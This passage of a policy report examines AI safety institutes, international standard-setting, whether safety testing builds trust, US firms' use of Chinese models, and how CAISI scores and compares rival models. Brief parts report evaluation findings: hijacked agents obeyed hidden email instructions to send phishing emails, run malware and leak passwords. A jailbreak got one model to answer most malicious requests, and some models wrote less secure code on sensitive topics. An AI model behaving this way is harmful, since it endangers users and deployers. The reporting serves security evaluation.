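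The advantage is probably smaller for AI tests than for telephones. Few patents cover documentation templates or scoring methods, so royalties are unlikely. NIST says that many AI standards follow the technology and settle concepts, governance and measurement, whereas standards in other fields are often needed for a product to work at all. The largest developers spend billions of dollars training models, so the cost of a new document format would hardly affect them, though it might matter more to small exporters.

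A test standard could matter much more if governments used it to decide which products may be sold. For example, if a regulator required a minimum score, a test that worked best in English could put developers from non-English-speaking countries at a disadvantage.

Protocols for AI agents, which let agents exchange data with other software, are more like telecoms standards. CAISI launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 to support American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols and research on agents' security, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. But companies can set such standards without waiting for a government. Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, without an ISO vote or a proposal from a safety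 institute.

### Singapore, Britain, the European Union and China

Singapore offers some of the best evidence for the premise. It has no leading AI developer and a small market, yet its proposed standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, has got further in the formal system than either of NIST's zero drafts. Singapore also hosted the SC 42 meeting that discussed the proposal in April 2026. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were due to attend, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

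The proposal covers benchmarking, which means scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing* reports that it builds on tools the Singaporean government had already developed, including the AI Verify toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications based on language models. This is roughly the sequence the premise predicts, in which a government develops a test method and then has something to propose.

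Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* gives the document's full designation, which marks it only as an approved project for a technical specification. Other countries have accepted the project but not the final text, and a technical specification ranks below a full international standard. The tools also came from Singapore's media development authority, while its AI safety institute is based at a university. Evidently, a government can develop test methods in an agency that isn't a safety institute.

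Britain has relied more on its institute's size and on free software. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. People who use Inspect adopt some of the institute's ways of organising a test without any country voting on them. In October 2026 the institute also set out a plan to work with AI companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to make these practices mandatory.

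The European Union has legal power that the other two lack. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the Commission has asked European standards organisations to write "harmonised" standards. Companies do not have to follow them, but if they do, regulators will presume that they meet the matching parts of the law. A company that uses another method has to prove that it complies.

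China takes part in SC 42 but also writes its own rules, including a mandatory national standard, in force since September 2025, on how companies must label AI-generated content. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the safety institutes abroad. It is a coalition of existing organisations, not a government laboratory like UK AISI. It gives foreign institutes a contact in China, but China is not a member of their network.

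### The international network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 by nine countries and the European Union. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members planned to work together on research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development, according to the network's *Mission statement* (2024). The United States hosted the launch and was the network's first chair.

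In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change of name to the pace of AI development and the network's evolving priorities. By then both the American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their names.

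The network's first guide to best practice is the clearest evidence of CAISI's influence. On 30 January 2026, CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft drew on CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American organisations. Less than six months later, the network completed its own guide, which it described as building on existing documents, "most notably" CAISI's. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) repeats that description.

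CAISI's influence is visible in the content as well. The three design principles in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) come largely from the American draft:

- evaluators should score all models in the same way, so that others can compare the results;
- test conditions should resemble the way people will actually use the model;
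- evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost.

The network refers readers to the American draft for more detail on several other points, including how to choose a benchmark. But it writes more than the draft does about how to get the best performance out of a model during a test, which it calls "capability elicitation" and CAISI calls "performance optimisation". It also recommends software from UK AISI and Singapore, and cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

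This is real influence on a fairly narrow subject. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, although these are central to CAISI's security work. The guide is voluntary, and it probably has no standing under the trade rules, because WTO judges decided in 2012 that an international standards body must be open to all WTO members.

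Even so, the network is much faster than ISO. A document that ten members agree on can spread among evaluators within months, and the same experts may later bring its ideas into formal committees. CAISI has a better chance of influencing practice through the network than through a zero draft, as long as other institutes want to use its work.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to turn its institute's reputation into political influence. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, after a summit in Miami in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts the summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

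The proposal has four parts: people should keep control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should benefit the public. UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The latest British budget included another £500 million for frontier model testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, though the government did not say how much would go to the institute.

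Burnham told the United Nations in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" on AI standards, citing its ties with the United States, Europe, China and India. Norway and Finland had launched a similar initiative the day before, and more than 20 countries joined it, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* (2026). Britain cannot match the United States or China in computing power or in the number of its AI developers, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). This makes it a useful test of the first premise, because if other countries accept its standards, the quality of its institute will be one of the few plausible explanations.

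Other countries may not accept the standards an institute proposes. Britain needs the approval of both the United States and China, and people who know the government's thinking talk of a "coalition of the willing", according to Enikos' summary of Politico's reporting, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. A smaller coalition would be easier to form, but it might leave out the two countries that build most of the strongest models.

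In September, by contrast, a White House official said the Trump administration would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). The next day, a G20 meeting in North Carolina produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Trump wrote the same month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

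Preventing a rule is also a form of influence, but the United States can block a G20 agreement through its economic power and membership alone, without a testing institute.

### Objections to the premise

Critics can say that no country dictates a consensus standard. Each ISO member has one vote, whatever its size. In 2006, for example, China asked ISO and IEC to adopt WAPI, its own security method for wireless networks. Members chose a rival method that was already common in American products, despite China's huge market and its government's strong support for the proposal.

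Defenders need only claim that an institute gives a country influence over standards, not control. A country can decide what the others argue about by supplying a good first draft, and it has a say in every revision if it also supplies the editor. NIST lists 15 international AI projects or series of standards to which it contributes, and it edits one, on data about AI incidents. Singapore's proposal shows that even a small country can set the agenda this way. The U.S. Department of Commerce has set a goal of "dominance" for American standards work, which is more than the system allows.

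Binding EU rules are a more serious problem. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow European law whatever ISO decides, and it may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere. European experts are also willing to write their own standards when international ones do not fit. ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management, but they drafted a separate quality management standard for the AI Act.

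Even binding rules depend on someone developing the methods for meeting them. The EU's code of practice requires evaluations of the most capable models to be reproducible and to provide evidence about real-world behaviour. Evaluators need practical advice on how to do this, and the network's guide, which has American elements, gives some. The EU is a member of the network. European standards have also been delayed, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems partly for that reason. CAISI could therefore affect how companies meet European requirements, although it has little influence over what they are.

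A third worry is that other countries will not trust an institute that openly seeks dominance. Experience with encryption suggests they might not. In 2000, after an open competition among 15 designs, NIST chose one by two Belgians as the Advanced Encryption Standard. ISO and IEC later included it in an international standard. But in 2017, Joseph Menn of Reuters reported that experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and other countries were resisting two encryption methods from the US National Security Agency. They suspected the agency was promoting methods it knew how to break. The responsible committee dropped the proposal the following year.

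The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a secret weakness in an encryption method directly threatens its users. But a government may also hesitate to adopt tests from an institute whose tasks include assessing the competition and promoting American technology, because the tests might favour American models.

The Commerce Department's stated goal of dominance seems to have done CAISI limited harm so far. The network used CAISI's draft a year after the department announced that goal. UK AISI still describes CAISI as a technical partner, and the two institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. Specialists who need a sound method can apparently ignore the politics. Governments have been more wary, as Britain's search for partners other than the United States shows, but this has more to do with Trump's opposition to international rules than with anything CAISI has done.

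Robert Trager (2026), in *Foreign Affairs*, takes the more radical view that AI standards should be set by a new international organisation, modelled on those that set rules for global finance, rather than by existing standards bodies. National institutes could supply much of its technical knowledge, which would make CAISI more valuable to the United States. The administration's position at the G20 makes American support for such an organisation unlikely.

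### How much influence CAISI has added

TechNet (2024), an association of technology executives, urged Congress to write the institute into law, saying this would help American measurement experts argue for American standards abroad. It pointed to the activity of Britain, the EU and Singapore. All three have since made progress, but CAISI still has no basis in law.

Much of the United States' contribution to international AI standards does not depend on having a separate institute like CAISI. ANSI has run the secretariat of SC 42 since the committee began in 2017, six years before CAISI existed. In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and international standards now refer to it. The Information Technology Laboratory runs the zero-drafts project and leads NIST's work in international committees.

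The spread of Anthropic's protocol supports the White House view that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the standards. But that view does not explain Singapore's role, and a large market share does little to help experts decide whether a test measures what it should.

CAISI's own contribution is knowledge about testing the strongest models, some of it gained from models not yet released to the public. UK AISI is one of the few other institutions with comparable access, so other countries could turn to Britain if CAISI had nothing to offer. The guidance on language models suggests that these countries prefer to use both institutes.

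The next opportunity for influence is the further guidance the network plans, with particular attention to agents. CAISI has had its own initiative on agents since February, but it has stopped publishing its research, so other institutes cannot build on its methods. Unless that changes, UK AISI is better placed to write the first draft, because it coordinates the network and still publishes.

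## Whether safety testing raises trust and helps a country sell its AI

Safety testing can help a country sell its AI when customers cannot judge a product's safety themselves, would be harmed by a bad choice and trust the test results. Many business customers do not meet these conditions. In 2026, American companies were building products on Chinese models despite official warnings, mainly because the models were cheap, easy to adapt and almost as capable as the best American ones. The second premise, that an institute raises trust and trust raises adoption, therefore seems to hold for only part of the market.

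### How hidden quality can shrink a market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain what can happen when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. A car's owner knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on offer. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality then falls, and the price falls with it.

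In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars have a quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth only three-quarters of *p* to a buyer. At a price above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

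The same thing can happen with AI systems. Suppose that a safe system is worth 100 to a customer and costs 70 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 30 and costs 20. If half of the systems are safe and customers cannot tell which, they will pay at most the average value:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65

Suppliers of safe systems would lose at least 5 on every sale, so they leave the market. Customers then pay no more than 30, because they realise that only unsafe systems remain.

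A credible test lets safe suppliers return to the market. Customers will pay up to 100 for a system that has passed, so a safe supplier can spend up to 30 per sale on testing without losing money. The cost per sale may be very small, because a developer can test a model once and sell it to thousands of customers. A public institute reduces the developer's cost further by paying for some of the work.

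But the market doesn't always need a test. If more than four-sevenths of the systems were safe, the average value would be above 70 and safe suppliers would stay anyway. Akerlof also mentioned private remedies, including guarantees and brand names. A brand name reassures customers because they can stop buying from a company that disappoints them. The large AI developers already have well-known names to protect, so an institute has to add something that their reputations don't provide.

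Governments tested goods to help exports long before AI. India passed an export inspection law in 1963, and a few years later some form of quality control covered about 85 percent of its exports. Akerlof cited this as a sign of how much quality varied in poorer countries, but he gave no evidence that the inspections had increased sales.

### When the model applies to AI

For testing to favor the safe system, customers must bear the harm that an unsafe one causes. Suppose that 60 of the 70 difference in value between the two systems is harm to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack. The unsafe system is then worth 90 to its buyer and costs 20 to supply. That leaves 70 for the buyer and seller to share, compared with 30 for the safe system. Even a customer fully informed by a perfect test would choose the unsafe system.

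This is a serious limit, because institutes spend much of their time on harms to outsiders, including the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons or escapes human control. A company has more reason to worry about a model that leaks its customers' data or damages its files.

The test must also predict what will happen when people use the system. Suppose that testing costs 10 per sale and that every safe system passes, but four in ten unsafe ones pass too. A system that has passed is then worth 80 on average, which just covers a safe supplier's costs. If any more unsafe systems pass, the safe suppliers leave again. Harm is especially hard to predict with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, because the buyer may retrain it after the test.

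Finally, customers have to believe the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by developers or by outside firms they have chosen. It proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to developers, who would pay through an optional fee system. "Entirely" is too strong, since CAISI and UK AISI both test models themselves. But customers learn little from these tests, because UK AISI does not declare any model safe and CAISI has stopped publishing its research. If CAISI finds a flaw before release and the developer fixes it, customers get a better product but may not know that anyone tested it.

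Safety inspections can affect sales when customers see the results. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade by the door. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), found that inspection scores improved and that a restaurant's revenue came to depend more on its hygiene. Diners could understand the grade at once and were themselves at risk of food poisoning. Neither institute gives AI customers a comparable grade.

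A trusted public test would raise sales of products that passed and reduce sales of those that failed, so a country would gain only if its products were safer than its competitors'. An honest institute must also be prepared to publish a bad result for a domestic company or a good one for a Chinese company. If it published only results that suited its own country, customers abroad would soon stop believing them.

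### Strict rules and competitive companies

A different argument is that strict rules can make companies more competitive even if customers never notice the rules. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argued that well-designed environmental standards lead companies to innovate, and that the savings can offset the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. It rests on the idea that pollution is often waste that companies have overlooked because they had no reason to look for it.

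Porter and van der Linde gave Dutch flower growing as one example. It had polluted soil and groundwater with pesticides and fertilisers. Growers then began to raise flowers in water and rock wool, in a closed system that reuses the water. They needed fewer chemicals, and the flowers' quality improved. Porter and van der Linde also thought a country could gain a head start if its rules anticipated those other countries would adopt later.

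The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that such savings were tiny compared with the costs. Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992, while the estimated savings came to less than $2 billion, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*

Later research has mostly split the hypothesis into two claims. The weaker claim, that strict rules lead to more innovation, has fairly good support. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation.

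The stronger claim is that companies end up more productive or more profitable than they would have been without the rules. Twenty years after Porter first proposed the idea, Ambec and Cohen (2013) still found conflicting evidence, and the OECD also regards the evidence as inconclusive. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) analysed 103 publications and found that results varied widely. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of individual companies. This could happen if rules drive out weak companies and stronger ones take over their business, which would help the country but not every company in it.

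The hypothesis is of little help to CAISI's defenders, because it is about strict rules and CAISI cannot impose any. The European Union would be a better test, but it has had the power to fine AI developers for only a few months.

The comparison with waste also only partly fits AI. An agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page is both dangerous and a poor product, so a developer that fixes it may win customers. Stopping a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent is important, but few paying customers will notice.

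### Trust and the use of AI

Surveys suggest that people often use AI without trusting it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen while use had risen.

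In the same survey, people in emerging economies were both more trusting and more likely to use AI than people in rich countries, which gives the premise some support. But trust may not be the cause, since people may come to trust a tool because they have used it and found it helpful.

In the early years, the main obstacle to businesses using AI was that they saw no use for it, rather than a lack of trust. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses how they use AI. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 5 percent used it in early 2024, and that most businesses with no plans to use it thought it did not apply to their work. A safety test will not change that view. But these answers are now old, and they come from a time when few businesses let AI agents act on their systems. Security may matter more to a company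 that gives an agent access to its files and accounts.

Some companies did hold back from using AI because of security concerns. In May 2023 Samsung barred its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. That August OpenAI released a version for businesses and promised not to train its models on their data. Such a guarantee is one of Akerlof's private remedies, and OpenAI could offer it without a government test. The episode supports the link between trust and adoption but gives no reason to think that only an institute can supply that trust.

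### Why American companies chose Chinese models

The spread of Chinese open-weight models in the United States is a harder test of the premise, because it shows what companies did after officials warned them. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were less secure than American ones, and a House committee published its own warning about DeepSeek. In July 2026 a State Department spokesperson said that companies' growing use of Chinese models raised "serious concerns", as quoted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. The government had not prohibited this use, so companies could decide how much weight to give the warnings.

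Many of them went ahead. In August 2026, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). This figure is a poor guide to the whole market. OpenRouter's users are probably more willing than most to switch models to save money, and large companies often buy directly from a developer. But OpenRouter has no record of companies that download a model and run it themselves.

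Download figures suggest the same. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading collection of open models over about a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). However, downloading a model is free, and many people who do so never build a product with it.

Senator Cotton's office published a letter in July that cites a much larger estimate, that nearly 80 percent of American startups build applications on Chinese models. The estimate may come from a 2025 remark by Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Casado was speaking only of startups that used open models, which he put at 20 to 30 percent of the total. If the estimate did come from his remark, the true share was closer to a fifth.

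Two House committees published the most detailed account of companies' reasons on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. Their case studies were Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that companies largely had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, and it identified three attractions.

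American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text, though that is the extreme case. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the price of the best open model at 60 percent of the leading closed model's. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Alibaba's Qwen model "fast and cheap".

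A company can customise an open-weight model by retraining it on its own data, and can run it wherever it likes. Anysphere used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as the base for its own coding model. Uren reported that Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered only "limited flexibility".

The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models. A company that wanted an American open-weight model therefore had to accept weaker performance than the leading Chinese ones offered.

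Airbnb used versions of the Chinese model Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models at a cost of at least $5,000 each.

All three companies told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. They did not list safety, but they still took precautions. Airbnb ran its Chinese models on servers in the United States, which the committees agreed greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. DoorDash treated all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, and checked that nobody had tampered with the files. The companies handled security as an engineering problem after choosing a model, so they had less need for a government's opinion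 on which model to trust.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, predicted in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies would ignore security, as they always have, to reduce their initial costs. The committees' chairmen drew a similar lesson from telecoms. A House committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

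Both views are compatible with the arithmetic of hidden quality. Suppose a company has found ways to limit the damage an unsafe system can do, or much of the damage would fall on others. The unsafe system might then be worth 60 to the company instead of 30. It costs 20 to supply, so it leaves 40 for the company and the seller to share, more than the 30 that the safe system leaves. The company would choose the unsafe system with full information, and it would learn nothing from another test.

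### Which customers a test could influence

The committees' findings refute the broad version of the premise, that customers generally prefer the AI that officials consider safer. A narrower version could still be true, because the committees chose companies that were already using Chinese models and described the three as "illustrative, not exhaustive". All three are technology companies whose engineers can isolate a model and check its output. A hospital or a small bank may have nobody who can do that and may depend much more on an outside test. The cases also don't show how many companies heard the warnings and decided against Chinese models.

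Even the companies in the study relied only partly on Chinese models. Airbnb said its AI activity ran overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Anysphere may have reconsidered for reasons other than the warnings. Congress was investigating it, and since August it had belonged to SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models.

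Unlike Anysphere, Cursor's customers learned that its coding model had a Chinese base only after an independent developer had identified it. Before then, they could not take the model's origin into account, which is much closer to the problem Akerlof described. Some of these customers were defence contractors writing software for the Pentagon, according to Senator Cotton's office. The committees proposed a standard for recording where a model comes from and a list of the AI components in each product. The Trump administration is considering a related rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*.

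A company can know where a model comes from without knowing whether it is safe. Bot Mutiny reported that researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. An ordinary company would probably not think to check for this, so a specialised institute could tell it something new. But the committees also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss such problems. Uren found this part of their case vague, since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. If the tests cannot find the flaws, a good result should provide little reassurance about either Chinese or American models.

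The committees' main remedy was a national programme to develop better American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and guaranteed demand from federal agencies. Testing has a supporting role in this plan. It could show that a new American model was as safe as its makers claimed, but it could not make up for the model being more expensive or less capable than Qwen.

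In China, adoption also seems to speed up innovation, which is the last step in the premise. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how wide use of Chinese open models leads developers to improve them, which attracts more users. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, where developers share models. But Chinese companies achieved this adoption through low prices and open weights, without first winning the trust of American officials.

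Governments are the customers most likely to act on an institute's results. An order that became public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, and the House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models, with narrow exceptions. CAISI already has an agreement to support evaluation when agencies buy AI, so its findings can affect these purchases even if no private company reads them.

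A foreign government deciding whether to buy access to an American model may worry less about whether the model is safe than about whether it will still be available in a few years. CAISI's tests can't show whether access will last, but a government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running its copy whatever the American or Chinese government does.

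## What testing rival countries' models shows

CAISI's published evaluations put Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. The estimates range from about eight months for general ability in May 2026 to about four months for cyberattacks in September. Private evaluators have reached similar figures. The third premise, that an institute tells its government how strong rivals' models are, is largely correct, but there is little sign so far that officials have changed any decision because of CAISI's estimates.

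### The evaluations of 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, so the results apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's app or online service.

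The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 74 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, compared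 with 8 percent for the American models.

DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, though the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic reports 5 percent for V3.1 in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model was the most capable from China at its release, but CAISI considered it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40 percent on Cybench, while on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, Kimi scored 50.5 percent and V3.1 scored 36.7. Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 in one mathematics contest, by 93.1 percent to 91.8. On political questions, it agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so a company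 that tested it only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

### How test results become a score

The next evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, appeared on 1 May 2026. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results into a single score. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
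|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Software | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
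| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| **Overall score** | | **800** | **999** | **1260** |

A plain average would treat an easy task and a very hard one alike. CAISI instead borrows a method from the design of school examinations, called item response theory. Each model has a capability θ, and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

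A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds at it half the time. CAISI estimates both sets of values by finding those that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI rescales θ before publishing it so that, as with chess ratings, a model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving the same task.

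GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. Each score has a 28-point margin of error, so if the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

Fourteen times the odds means fewer than 14 times as many solved tasks, and how many fewer depends on how hard the tasks are. If DeepSeek V4 had a 10 percent chance of solving a hard task and a 90 percent chance of solving an easy one, GPT-5.5 would have a 61 percent chance on the hard task and a 99 percent chance on the easy one. On a test split evenly between such tasks, DeepSeek V4 would average 50 percent and GPT-5.5 about 80 percent, which is close to their actual scores on ARC-AGI-2. On an easy test the two would score almost the same, as they do in mathematics.

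The method uses one number to describe a model's ability in every field, which is only roughly accurate. DeepSeek V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, but its overall score is 199 points lower. The overall score is therefore of little use to someone who wants a model for mathematics.

### How a score becomes a number of months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and draws a trend line for each country through the models that set national records. A Chinese model's lag is roughly the time since American models reached the same score. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and the trend lines were also about eight months apart.

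The gap in months depends on how fast the leader is improving as well as on the difference in scores, so a gap can widen in points while staying the same in months. The best American score rose by roughly 200 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 added another 261 points in about two months. A Chinese model that scored 999 in April would have been two months behind by this method, although GPT-5.5 would still have had about 4.5 times its odds of succeeding at any given task.

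Release dates are also an imperfect guide to what each country can build. Developers may finish a model long before they release it, or never release it widely. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. CAISI's comparison in May covered publicly released models. Including restricted or internal models could widen or narrow the gap, since Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

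The choice of benchmarks matters even more. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 appeared about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind, so six months of the gap depend on whose tests one accepts.

CAISI's test suite has changed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), finished in July, rated the model from Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, level with GPT-5.2 in overall ability. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the lag is about six months. On the eight benchmarks used for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two points of each other, except on the hacking test, where GLM-5.2 led by seven. But the July suite dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and included a new hacking benchmark. These changes may account for some of the apparent narrowing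 of the lag from eight months to six.

### Whether the gap has closed in cyber capability

Chinese models are closer to American ones in hacking than in general ability, according to CAISI. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, then four months old, in cyber capability. UK AISI reached a similar result with its own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a long simulated attack. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

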